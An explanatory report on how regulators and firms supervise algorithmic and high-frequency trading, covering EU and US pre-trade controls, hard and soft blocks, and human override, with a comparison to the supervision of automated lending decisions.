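# Supervising autonomous high-frequency trading: compliance limits, surveillance and human override

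## Orders, trading algorithms and the controls around them

In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. High-frequency trading is a type of algorithmic trading in which firms use very fast systems, hold positions very briefly, and send and cancel large numbers of orders. Professional trading without algorithms has become an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for the EU's national regulators and the trading firms they oversee.

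The firms that run these programs are responsible for the orders the programs send. They must keep the orders within limits, prevent market abuse, and be able to stop the orders. Because the programs send orders faster than anyone can read them, firms have to automate most of this supervision in advance or do it afterwards from records. A person who intervenes during trading is often too late. The path of a single order shows where a check or a person can act.

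### From signal to record

Suppose a fund wants to buy 20,000 shares of a company whose shares trade at about €10. Sending the whole order at once would push up the price, so a program splits it into pieces and sends them over an hour. Traders call the large order the parent order and each piece, such as one for 500 shares, a child order.

An algorithmic order begins with a signal, a number or flag that a program computes from market data or news, such as a forecast that the price will rise within the next minute. A decision rule turns the signal into an order (buy 500 shares, pay at most €10.01, send now). A router picks the venue, the exchange or other platform that receives the order. Before the order leaves the firm, a pre-trade control automatically checks its price, value and other features against limits the firm set earlier. ESMA expects every order bound for a venue to pass such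 checks, regardless of the order's size or how much the firm trades.

The venue keeps an order book, a list of unexecuted buy and sell orders ranked by price and time. Here is a small one with invented numbers:

| Shares that buyers want | Price | Shares that sellers offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| | €10.03 | 900 |
| | €10.02 | 400 |
| | €10.01 | 300 |
| 500 | €9.99 | |
| 800 | €9.98 | |
| 1,000 | €9.97 | |

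Every order in the table is a limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept. The spread is the gap between the best selling price (€10.01) and the best buying price (€9.99), here 2 cents, or 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the share price. That is close to the average quoted spread of 19.75 basis points across all securities in ASIC's *Equity market data for quarter ending June 2026*, a statistical release from the Australian markets regulator. The average for the largest 200 securities is 11 basis points.

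The fund's child order has a limit of €10.01, so it buys the 300 shares on offer at that price. The remaining 200 shares join the book as a buy order at €10.01, which is now the best buying price, and the spread narrows to 1 cent. If the program then cancels the remainder, the best prices become €9.99 and €10.02 and the spread widens to 3 cents, so the prices everyone sees change without a trade. A market order, which has no price limit, would have bought 300 shares at €10.01 and 200 at €10.02, for an average of €10.014.

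When two orders wait at the same price, the earlier one trades first. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) describe these same rules at the Shenzhen Stock Exchange in *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality*. They rebuilt the exchange's order book from more than 47 billion orders sent between July 2023 and October 2025, and their data show what the last stage, the record, contains. For each order, the record lists the submission time, price, quantity and direction, then any executions or cancellation. It does not include the reason for the order, which matters when a regulator wants to know whether the trader ever meant it to execute.

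### Market making and the value of speed

Many of the waiting orders in a book come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same share at the same time and profit from the spread. In the table above, a market maker that buys 300 shares at €9.99 and sells them at €10.01 earns €6. If good news makes the share worth €10.10 while the market maker's offer at €10.01 still stands, a faster trader can buy 300 shares at this stale quote. The market maker is then €27 worse off than if it had cancelled in time, a loss more than four times the €6 it earns from a successful round trip.

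Market makers cancel and replace their quotes whenever prices move, so heavy cancelling is normal. ASIC counted 8.7 orders for every trade on Australian venues in the June quarter of 2026. Older European figures look higher because they include every kind of message. Flanagan (2014), in *Esma Struggles to Define HFT*, reports about 456 million messages against 10.5 million trades in 100 stocks during May 2013, or about 43 messages per trade.

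Firms pay for speed because of the same arithmetic. In *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (International Banker, 2026), Gbenga Ibikunle, a professor of finance at Edinburgh, describes how they place their servers beside those of the exchange (co-location) and compete for decommissioned NATO sites whose radio masts can carry microwave links between markets. He also counts fast execution programs like the fund's as high-frequency trading. That is a broad use of the term, since a fund may keep its shares for years.

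Guo and colleagues found that during the first hour of trading in Shenzhen, the best prices for a stock changed between 1.3 and 7.1 times a second on average, depending on the company's size and the half-hour. More than half of the changes came within a tenth of a second of the previous one. In one example, the order book for the battery maker CATL changed 22 times within 50 milliseconds. A retail investor's trading app refreshes every three to six seconds, and the best price may change four to forty times between refreshes. The pace in Shenzhen is probably slow compared with other markets, because buyers there generally cannot resell shares on the day they bought them and the exchanges watch closely for high cancellation ratios, both of which make constant requoting less attractive.

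High-frequency firms can supply liquidity, the ease with which others can trade, by posting waiting orders, or demand it by taking other firms' waiting orders. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on 2009 Nasdaq data that identify high-frequency firms, then used it to estimate both kinds of activity in US stocks from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation rise in liquidity-supplying activity was associated with 28% lower spreads, and the same rise in liquidity-demanding activity with 38% higher spreads. These associations come from estimated data, and Ibikunle and colleagues put more weight on their direction than on their exact size. The opposite directions are still a reason to doubt any rule that treats speed or message counts as harmful in themselves.

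### How much trading is high-frequency

Public data do not identify high-frequency traders, as Ibikunle and colleagues point out, so every estimate depends on who labelled them. One way to identify them is to make them register. Japan has required this since April 2018, according to *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2026), published by its financial regulator, the FSA. The Korean exchange also requires registration. The Korea Herald's *Foreign high-frequency trading exposes limits of retail curbs* cites a Korean Securities Association paper that found 2,490 registered high-frequency accounts at the end of 2025. These accounts made up 55% of trading value in exchange-traded funds, whose units trade like shares.

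In France, high-frequency traders predominate in continuous trading and banks in the closing auction, when the exchange matches all the collected orders at a single price, according to a study by the AMF, the French markets regulator. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) puts high-frequency traders at roughly 80% of the euro volume in its sample from the Paris exchange, but that figure covers only continuous trading, the main phase of the day. The AMF found separately that banks accounted for nearly 63% of the amount traded in French equities in 2024. The two figures can both be right because the closing auction is so large. By 2025 it took 53% of the exchange's turnover in the 40 large companies of the CAC 40 index.

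Definitions probably account for much of the rest, because banks can also trade at high frequency. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* reports that, in ESMA's 2013 data, high-frequency trading made up 24% of value traded when ESMA classified it by type of firm, and 43% when ESMA classified it by trading behaviour in each stock, which included investment banks. The corresponding shares of orders were 58% and 76%. High-frequency trading therefore looks larger to a supervisor concerned with message traffic than to one concerned with value traded.

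Algorithmic trading as a whole has a larger share still. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) cites 92% of US stock volume for 2019.

### When a person approves the order

Some firms argue that they fall outside the rules on algorithmic trading if a trader confirms each order before it goes out. The wording of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, gives this argument some support because it refers to "limited or no human intervention".

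ESMA rejects the argument. What counts, on its reading, is whether an algorithm determined any individual parameter of the order, and a later approval does not undo that. The exclusion covers only cases in which people determine all the parameters, or in which the program does no more than route the order, confirm it or process it after the trade. Applied to some common arrangements:

| What the program does | What the person does | Algorithmic trading? |
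| --- | --- | --- |
| Points out an opportunity | Sets price, quantity and timing, and sends the order by hand | No |
| Points out an opportunity | Passes the purchase to an execution program | Yes |
| Proposes a price and quantity | Reviews and approves each order | Yes |
| Picks the venue and nothing else | Sets everything else | No |
| Splits a large order and times the pieces | Sets the total | Yes |

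The briefing is not binding, and one can object that ESMA's reading gives the words about human intervention very little effect. For supervision, though, the reading seems right. A trader who confirms an order every few seconds cannot recompute its price and size, and will usually confirm any error the program has made in them. Exempting such firms would remove the automatic checks where the human check is weakest.

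### Fixed rules, learned rules and AI signals

Trading systems differ in where their rules come from. In a fixed-rule algorithm, a programmer writes the rules, such as cancelling every buy order if the best price falls by 3 cents within a second. The same data always produce the same orders, and someone with the code can, at least in principle, work out in advance what the algorithm will do in a given case.

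The programmer of a learning algorithm supplies a training procedure and either data or a goal, and training produces the trading rule. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward such as profit, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The rule can change whenever the firm retrains the system, and ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. ESMA also warns about drift, in which small recalibrations, each too minor to prompt a test, can add up to a material change in behaviour.

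In a mixed arrangement, which ESMA discusses in paragraph 85 of its briefing, an AI model produces only the signal, and a conventional algorithm turns it into orders and cancellations, often with no person in between. The model may use deep learning, reinforcement learning or generative AI. Ibikunle says the inputs include social media posts, news, satellite data and weather updates, and that signals are produced less than a second apart.

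The part of the system that sends orders can be old, well tested and entirely readable, while the reason for the orders comes from an upstream model that is none of these. If the model misreads a headline about a takeover and issues a strong "buy", the conventional algorithm will buy as its programmers intended, in sensible sizes and at prices close to the market. Each order would pass a check on its price and size. This is presumably why ESMA asks firms to consider the full range of signals their algorithms might act on when setting pre-trade controls.

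There is little good documentation of how far firms have gone with any of this in live trading. ESMA (2026) referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading when it announced the briefing, and in the briefing it attributed AI-generated signals to "certain market participants", but it gave no number in either. Ibikunle goes further, calling financial markets the area of finance where AI use is most pervasive, but also gives no figure.

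EU law does little to produce such a count. ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor its technical standard for trading firms deals with AI specifically, and that the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list of such uses is subject to annual review. ESMA does want national regulators to look at how firms treat AI in their mandatory annual self-assessments, which might eventually provide a count. For now, some firms are known to let AI models drive orders without a person in between, but any percentage would be unreliable. The large shares quoted above for algorithmic and high-frequency trading can't be used instead, because they include fixed-rule programs as well as learning ones.

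### Where control can act

A firm or venue can control an order at four places, whichever kind of system produced it. Some of these controls are automatic, and others depend on human override, meaning any action by which a person stops, limits or reverses what a trading system is doing.

- **Before the order:** a pre-trade control can stop the order inside the firm.
- **During trading:** the trader and an independent risk function watch live activity for signs of disorder, and in an emergency they can use kill functionality to cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders at once.
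- **After the trade:** surveillance staff search the records for patterns that suggest market abuse.
- **At the venue:** the operator can refuse or cancel orders, or pause trading for everyone through a circuit breaker when prices move beyond a set amount.

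## Why trading is harder to supervise than lending

Lenders also automate decisions and must keep their programs within the law, but a lending supervisor can usually pick out one decision, read the file and judge whether it was right. Trading supervisors can rarely do that, and speed is only part of the reason.

The table compares a US lender's decision on a $10,000 personal loan with the child order for 500 shares described earlier. The daily totals are invented.

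| | Loan decision | Trading order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions in a day | 1,000 | 5 million |
| Time available | Up to 30 days | Fractions of a second |
| Judging one alone | Often possible from the file | Often impossible without the orders around it |
| Undoing it | The lender can reconsider a refusal | The firm can cancel a waiting order, but usually has to trade its way out of an executed one |
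| Effect on others | Slow and indirect | Immediate, because other programs react |
| Who can complain | The refused applicant | Rarely anyone who knows what happened |

### One loan and one order

*§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a US lender 30 days after a completed application to tell the applicant the result. It is part of Regulation B, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the US law against discrimination in lending. Many lenders answer far sooner, but they can set a doubtful application aside for a person to read, and the applicant's finances will look much the same two days later. A trading order can't wait that long because prices change too quickly. At the rates Guo and colleagues measured in Shenzhen's first hour of trading, the price would change between 80 and 430 times while a reviewer spent one minute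 on an order.

A loan file also contains most of what a reviewer needs, such as income, debts, payment history and the lender's own criteria. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from a single order to buy 500 shares at €10.01. It may be one of the 40 correct pieces of a 20,000-share purchase, or a forty-first piece that the program sent because of a counting error. ESMA therefore wants firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, and does not accept limits on individual pieces alone. Some manipulation is also visible only across several orders that look unremarkable individually.

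A mistaken trade is harder to reverse than a mistaken loan refusal. A lender can reverse a refusal without anyone else's consent, although the applicant may have lost a flat because of the delay, and money lent by mistake is harder to get back. An executed order has another party, who may already have made further trades that depend on it. Venues can cancel some obviously mistaken trades, but otherwise the firm has to trade back at whatever prices it finds. In the small order book shown earlier, a program that bought 500 shares by mistake with a market order and sold them straight back would lose €12, or 2.4 cents a share. With 1,600 shares it would lose €68, or 4.25 cents a share, because it would use up the best prices on both sides. These figures assume that no other trader moves in the meantime, which is optimistic.

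An order changes the prices that everyone else sees, and other programs respond, whereas refusing one loan applicant does not change whether the next can repay. ESMA issued guidance on pre-trade controls partly because an erroneous order puts at risk the orderliness and stability of the market as well as the firm that sent it. Lenders also influence one another, for instance when they all relax their criteria and house prices rise, but this takes months or years, which gives a supervisor time to notice.

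The refused applicant also knows that she was refused. Her notice must name the federal agency responsible for the lender, and if she suspects discrimination she may be able to sue. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* lists private plaintiffs, federal agencies and state officials among the possible claimants. Others will learn less from her complaint than they once did, since the CFPB has stopped publishing complaint narratives, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026). But a trader who loses 2 cents a share to a misleading order in an anonymous order book is in a worse position. He doesn't know who sent the order or that it was misleading, and the sum would not pay for a lawyer, so supervisors of trading mostly have to find such cases themselves.

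### What a 5% sample takes

An obvious way to supervise many decisions is to review a sample of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the lender makes 1,000 decisions a day and a reviewer needs 20 minutes per file. A 5% sample is 50 files and takes about 17 hours, roughly a day's work for two people. If the trading firm sends 5 million orders a day, a 5% sample is 250,000 orders. Even at one minute each, reviewing them takes about 4,167 hours, a day's work for some 520 people. Five million is a lot for one firm but not absurd, since the Shenzhen data contain 47 billion orders, or roughly 80 million per trading day.

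The comparison slightly overstates how hard trading is to supervise, because reviewers don't need to read 5% of 5 million orders to estimate how often a program makes mistakes. The precision of a random sample depends mostly on its size and hardly at all on the fraction of the total it represents. In the lender's 17 hours, reviewers could read 1,000 orders. If 1% of the day's orders were visibly wrong, they would expect to find about ten, enough to alert them to a problem.

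Random samples are much worse at catching errors that come in bursts. Suppose the program that lost count sends 2,000 unwanted orders within a minute and works correctly for the rest of the day. Those orders are 0.04% of the total. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about two times in three. The sample of 250,000 would contain about 100, but each might look normal on its own, and the reviewers would reach them long after the firm had bought the shares.

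Suspicious patterns made of several orders are also easy to miss. A 5% sample contains both orders of a two-order pattern only once in 400 cases, and all the orders of a four-order pattern only once in 160,000. Reviewers can improve these odds by sampling whole minutes of trading instead of single orders, and software can scan all 5 million orders. But a person who reads the software's alerts sees only what someone thought to program it to look for, while a person who reads a loan file can notice problems no one anticipated.

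### The reasons a refused applicant receives

US law also requires lenders to explain individual decisions. Under Regulation B, a lender that rejects a consumer's application must either give its specific reasons or tell the consumer that they have 60 days to ask for them. The lender can't just cite its internal policy or say that the consumer failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires that the reasons accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan (the commentary's example is the age of her car). One accepted way to pick the reasons is to compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose she gets 10 points for her debts relative to income,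 6 for length of residence and 30 for payment history, while those applicants average 28, 15 and 34. The gaps are 18, 9 and 4 points, so the lender would list her debts first and her length of residence second.

The notice may give the applicant "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short or why it counted. She can spot a factual mistake, such as a debt that isn't hers, but she can't judge whether the model is a good one. The reasons are also easiest to work out when a model adds up points factor by factor. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor may depend on several others. The lender then has to choose how to divide the score among them, and different choices can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

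The lender's duties towards business borrowers are lighter. If a firm had revenues above $1 million in the previous year, the lender owes it written reasons only on request. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give all their notices orally.

The CFPB has withdrawn guidance about these notices, but the duty appears to remain. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, on 12 May 2025 it withdrew one circular about refusals based on complex algorithms and another about the use of sample forms. Neither withdrawal amended Regulation B, which contains no exemption for complex models. The CFPB did amend the regulation in April and May 2026, but its summary of those amendments in *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to the notice or the reasons.

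Unlike a lender, a trading firm does not have to explain its decisions to the other party. ESMA expects trading systems to be explainable, and firms to be able to say how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, but it bases this on a rule about what a firm's compliance staff must understand. Extending the lender's duty to trading would probably achieve little, because a program could easily attach a reason to each of 5 million orders, but hardly anyone would read them.

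### Credit and trading under the EU's AI Act

EU law also treats trading and lending differently. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals (under access to essential services) but not algorithmic trading. An AI trading system could still have transparency duties if its makers intended it to interact directly with people rather than only send orders to an exchange.

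The high-risk duties, including risk management, logging and human oversight, do not apply to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and left the annex unchanged. A private lender's system already in use by then comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes may therefore never face them.

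Trading's absence from the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses is weak evidence that it needs less supervision than lending. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and refusing credit can discriminate against a particular person, which a badly priced order seldom does. Trading firms also already have to comply with MiFID II and its technical standards.

### Where lending is the harder case

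Lending has its own difficulties, some worse than any in the comparison so far. A borrower who will default in the fourth year of a five-year loan looks fine for the first three. If a lender needs three years of repayments to see that its model is too lenient, it will have made 750,000 decisions with that model by then, assuming 1,000 decisions a day and 250 working days a year. The lender learns even less from its refusals, because it never sees whether those applicants would have repaid.

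A single loan file doesn't reveal discrimination either. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, and can give a respectable reason for every refusal. The gap might come from differences in income, or from a factor that stands in for ethnicity and predicts little about repayment. To tell which, a supervisor has to compare many applicants and know each one's group. Regulation B limits the collection of some of that information. Firms do sell tests that detect and reduce such bias in credit models (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026).

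The US federal government has recently given up much of its interest in this kind of evidence. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent. In an April 2026 rule, the CFPB removed the doctrine from Regulation B and declared that ECOA does not recognise it. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August. In May the CFPB also dropped prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Illinois, by contrast, has enacted a disparate-impact standard for credit decisions.

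The courts may reverse the April rule. It took effect on 21 July 2026, and the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit against it did not ask for a preliminary injunction, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Written arguments in that case run until 12 January 2027. Two organisations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Even if the plaintiffs win, ECOA's safe harbour should protect lenders that followed the rule in good faith while it was in force, according to the National Law Review, though what counts as good faith is unsettled. Some lending decisions from this period may therefore permanently escape review. That would result from a legal choice, whereas no change in the law would let a person read trading orders as fast as programs send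 them.

Trading has some advantages over lending for supervision. Each order leaves a time-stamped record, and a firm can usually see by the evening what its orders cost. It can also test a new algorithm on recorded data before using it, whereas a lender can run such a test only on past applicants whose loans have ended. EU rules require testing of this general kind, including stress tests in which ESMA expects firms to show with reasonable assurance that their systems can process twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

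Each of these advantages has a limit. The record omits the reason for an order, and ESMA points out that when a firm runs several algorithms at once, supervisors may struggle to tell which strategy caused a disturbance. Simulation is weakest at showing how other traders would react to the algorithm, which is where trading differs most from lending. In a replay of a past day's order book, the other traders do what they did that day, whatever orders the new algorithm sends. A firm can build simulated traders that respond, but then the result depends on how well it has guessed real traders' behaviour.

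### Which failures the claim covers

Trading is most clearly harder to supervise than lending when a fault is sudden and losses build up by the second, as they did at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012. A lender with a broken model can stop lending the next morning and go back through a day's files. A trading firm may have bought thousands of unwanted shares before anyone has opened the log, and trying to sell them moves the price again. Trading is also harder to supervise when a fault spreads because other programs react. The firm's own records then don't contain the whole event, and only the trading venue or the regulator may be able to reconstruct it.

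Small, steady errors are easier to catch in trading than in lending. If an execution program pays half a cent too much per share, it wastes €100 on each 20,000-share purchase, and the firm can detect the error within days by comparing its prices with the market's. A credit model that is slightly too harsh on one group can run for years before anyone has the data, or the legal standing, to object. Breaches of a simple written limit, such as an order above a maximum value or a loan to an underage borrower, are about equally easy to supervise in both, because a program can check every case in advance.

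Market abuse, like discrimination in lending, can be invisible to a reviewer who looks at decisions one at a time. A regulator with complete order records is arguably better equipped to search for abuse than a regulator with loan files and no data on ethnicity is to search for discrimination, but that advantage comes only after the trades. During trading, the person at the screen sees a stream of orders that each look acceptable, and has no complaint from a victim to direct her attention.

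## The limits that each order must pass under EU and US rules

EU and US rules require firms to check orders automatically against limits that people set in advance, because nobody can read every order before it is sent. Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the MiFID II technical standard known as RTS 6, lists the EU limits. RTS 6 is binding, but ESMA's 2026 briefing on how to apply it is not. The US rule sets broader aims and leaves more of the design to the firm.

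### Five controls and the faults they catch

ESMA counts five controls that a firm must in principle have for every instrument it trades by algorithm. A firm can omit one if it makes no sense for a strategy, or if another control already serves the same purpose, but it must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. Article 15 gives no numbers for the limits, so the settings below are invented.

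A price collar blocks or cancels an order whose price is too far from a reference, such as the last trade. With a collar of 3% around €10, a buy order at €10.01 passes, but one at €100.10, with a misplaced decimal point, is stopped. The collar must also work over a period, because a collar that follows the last price can drift with it. If a faulty program keeps bidding 1% above the last trade and each order executes, every order passes the 3% check while the price climbs by more than 10% in ten orders. A second collar, set at 5% above the price at the start of the period, would block the fifth order, at €10.51.

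The maximum order value and the maximum order volume both block orders that are too large, for instance because someone typed an extra zero. A firm needs both because share prices vary widely. An order for 5,000 shares costs €50,000 at €10 a share but €4.5 million at €900 a share. A volume limit of 5,000 shares would allow both orders, but a value limit of €100,000 would block the second. At 10 cents a share, €50,000 buys 500,000 shares, which may be more than the market trades in a day. That order is within the value limit, so only the volume limit would block it.

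A message limit caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations that a firm sends to an order book. It stops a program stuck placing and cancelling the same 100-share order thousands of times. A price collar or a size limit would not stop those orders, because their price and size are normal. A market maker, which changes its quotes all day, needs a much higher message limit than a program that sends 40 child orders in an hour.

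The repeated-execution throttle counts how many times a strategy has run. Unlike a collar or a size limit, it shuts down the whole trading system after a preset number of repeats. The system then stays off until a designated member of staff decides to switch it on again.

Firms must count every order towards their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it. This matters most for limits on the running total of orders. If a program may commit €1 million and sends orders of €50,000 each, counting orders when they are sent blocks the twenty-first, while counting them only when they are executed might let a hundred out before the first confirmation arrives.

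Article 15 also requires firms to set limits on market and credit risk that take into account their capital, trading strategy and experience with algorithms, and to block orders that could breach those limits. Where appropriate, separate limits apply to each client, instrument, trader and desk, and to the firm as a whole. Firms must also block orders for any instrument that the trader does not have permission to trade.

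Trading venues set their own price collars and maximum order values and volumes, under a parallel standard that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reproduces in its handbook (FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*). ESMA does not let firms rely on the venue's checks alone. A venue usually sees only child orders, so it can't tell whether a firm has already bought the full amount it wanted.

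### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA divides pre-trade controls into hard blocks and soft blocks. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader cannot override the block. A soft block, set at a lower threshold, warns the trader but lets them proceed. Firms must have hard blocks. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them.

Suppose a trader at the fund enters parent orders by hand, with a soft block at 15,000 shares and a hard block at 50,000. Her usual order for 20,000 shares triggers a warning, which she overrides because the size is right. If she types an extra zero, the hard block stops the 200,000-share order. The blocks are weakest against errors that fall between the two thresholds. If she means to order 2,000 shares but types 20,000, she sees the same warning she has correctly dismissed all week, and may well dismiss it again.

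ESMA therefore recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. It also wants the staff who monitor live trading to see soft blocks, and to get an alert when several occur together. The 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, in which a Citigroup trader had overridden warnings, led ESMA to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024.

Soft blocks suit orders that a person enters. A program that sends a child order every few milliseconds can't wait for a trader to read a warning, so a soft block on its orders is probably useful mainly as an alert to the monitoring staff.

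ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it, even with a colleague's consent. Traders must also not be able to get round a block by splitting the order into smaller pieces. Any change to the limits must involve the risk management and compliance functions, and ESMA wants firms to code the limits into the algorithm itself where possible.

Firms sometimes have a good reason to send an unusually large order. The European Commission lets them send an order that their controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This is slightly at odds with ESMA's view that nobody should override a hard block before a thorough review of its limits. The most plausible reading is that an exception releases one order and leaves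 the limit unchanged, while a lasting change needs the full review. Either way, the decision is likely to take minutes, which is usually too long for a high-frequency firm, though not for a fund that is buying over an hour.

### A loop of acceptable orders

The last section described a program that miscounted and sent a forty-first piece of a 40-piece purchase. A larger version of the same fault shows which controls would detect it. A firm gives its execution program a parent order for 100,000 shares at about €10 and caps each child order at 5,000 shares. The program should stop after 20 full-size child orders, but a faulty loop makes it send 100 in five seconds. Each order is within the cap, but together they total 500,000 shares, or about €5 million instead of €1 million.

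The table uses invented settings to show what different controls would do. It assumes that the share price barely moves, which is optimistic for a purchase of this size.

| Control | Setting | Child orders that get through | Shares ordered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price collar | 3% from the last trade | 100 | 500,000 |
| Maximum volume per child order | 5,000 shares | 100 | 500,000 |
| Maximum value per child order | €60,000 | 100 | 500,000 |
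| Message limit | 100 a second | 100 | 500,000 |
| Exposure limit | €3 million | 60 | 300,000 |
| Repeated-execution throttle | 50 repeats | 50 | 250,000 |
| Cumulative check against the parent order | 100,000 shares | 20 | 100,000 |

The cumulative check works best because it alone uses the quantity the firm wanted to buy. The exposure limit and the throttle also stop the loop, but later, because the firm has to set them high enough for its ordinary business. A lower cap on the size of each child order would not fix the fault, which is the number of orders. ESMA gives such loops as its reason for wanting cumulative checks. It also expects limits on the parent order, in case that order is already wrong.

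A cumulative check should add executed shares to those still waiting to execute, and leave out those the program has cancelled. A plain count of everything sent would stop correct programs too early. For example, if a child order for 5,000 shares buys 2,000 and the program cancels the other 3,000 and sends them again, it has sent orders for 8,000 shares but can buy at most 5,000.

The check then depends on accurate reports of executions and cancellations. The loop may have started because the program failed to record its own purchases. If the check uses the same faulty record, its total stays too low and it lets every order through, so it should keep a separate count. RTS 6 also requires firms to compare their trading logs with data from venues and brokers, in real time if the data is provided in real time.

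Monitoring staff would probably be too late to stop this loop. RTS 6 allows the firm's systems up to five seconds to produce a real-time alert, and by then the program would have sent all 100 orders. Staff could still cancel any orders that hadn't executed.

### Choosing and testing a limit

Under RTS 6, each firm chooses its own settings for the controls in the table. ESMA expects the trading, risk management and compliance functions to choose them together, with support from the IT function, and to document the reasons using quantitative data. They should consider, among other things, the type of algorithm, the instrument's price, liquidity and volatility, the venue, and the firm's risk tolerance.

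Suppose a firm finds that 99.9% of its child orders over six months were for 2,000 shares or fewer, and that the largest correct one was for 4,200. A limit of 5,000 shares would have blocked no correct orders, but it would also let through a 400-share order mistakenly sent as 4,000. A limit of 2,000 would catch that mistake but block one correct order in a thousand. If the firm sends 5 million orders a day, that means 5,000 wrongly blocked orders daily, and its traders would soon press for a higher limit.

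Limits also go out of date as trading conditions change. An order for 5,000 shares may be routine in a busy market and disruptive on a quiet afternoon. ESMA considers it good practice for firms, where feasible, to measure during the day how their own orders affect the market and to update their limits accordingly. But if a firm widens its price collars whenever prices swing, a faulty program could cause swings that widen the collars meant to block its orders. A fixed outer limit on the collars would reduce this risk.

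A firm must test its controls, and ESMA sets out when it should do so at a minimum:

- when it designs and calibrates a control, before using it;
- after a major change to an algorithm that contains the control;
- after an incident, or a major change in the market, that suggests the control may no longer work.

ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control is triggered and to use those figures when they review the limits. A count of zero can mean either that the algorithm has made no serious errors or that the limit is too loose to catch them. A firm can investigate by sending deliberately faulty orders through the control in a test environment.

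The annual stress tests in RTS 6 must also cover the pre-trade controls. This is sensible because a check that keeps up with 1,000 orders a second may fall behind at 2,000, and the firm must then either delay its orders or send them unchecked.

Before deploying a new algorithm, the firm must cap the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of venues it uses. These limits reduce the harm from faults that testing missed. They also help with learning algorithms, whose behaviour in live trading is harder to predict from their code, although the firm still has to decide when to relax the limits.

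A firm that buys its software from a vendor must still meet these requirements. ESMA expects it to take an active part in calibrating the controls so that they reflect the risk the firm itself is willing to take.

### The US market access rule

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires pre-trade checks under Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, discusses "naked" access at length, in which a broker let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier without any pre-trade check. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not have known about them.

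The SEC illustrated the danger with a program that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order is worth only $6,000, so a limit on the value of single orders would hardly help. A $10 million threshold on their total value would stop the program after 1,666 orders, or about 1.7 seconds. An alert that took the full five seconds allowed by RTS 6 would arrive after 5,000 orders worth $30 million.

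The US rule centers on preset credit or capital thresholds. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed these thresholds and orders that appear to be erroneous. The SEC gives the example of a check that, much like an EU price collar, rejects orders whose price bears no reasonable relation to the quoted price.

The US rule also requires a broker's controls to block any order that fails a regulatory requirement that applies before the order enters the market, and any order in a security that the broker or customer may not trade. For example, a bank advising on a takeover may have put the target's shares on a restricted list. Only authorised people may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately.

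The rule does not list a message limit, a throttle or a comparison between child orders and their parent. If the loop of 100 child orders ran at a US broker with a capital threshold of $50 million, it would finish without coming near the threshold. An erroneous-order check could still stop it, but only if the broker had designed the check to detect repeated orders. A list like the EU's makes a known type of fault harder to overlook. The US wording is more flexible, and a broker can't defend a missing control simply by showing that it wasn't on a list.

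EU and US rules both limit how far firms can leave controls to their customers. In the EU, a firm that gives clients direct access to a venue must apply its own controls, separate from the client's, and only the firm may set its controls. In the US, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over the checks, but it can allocate certain checks to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer and is better placed to carry them out.

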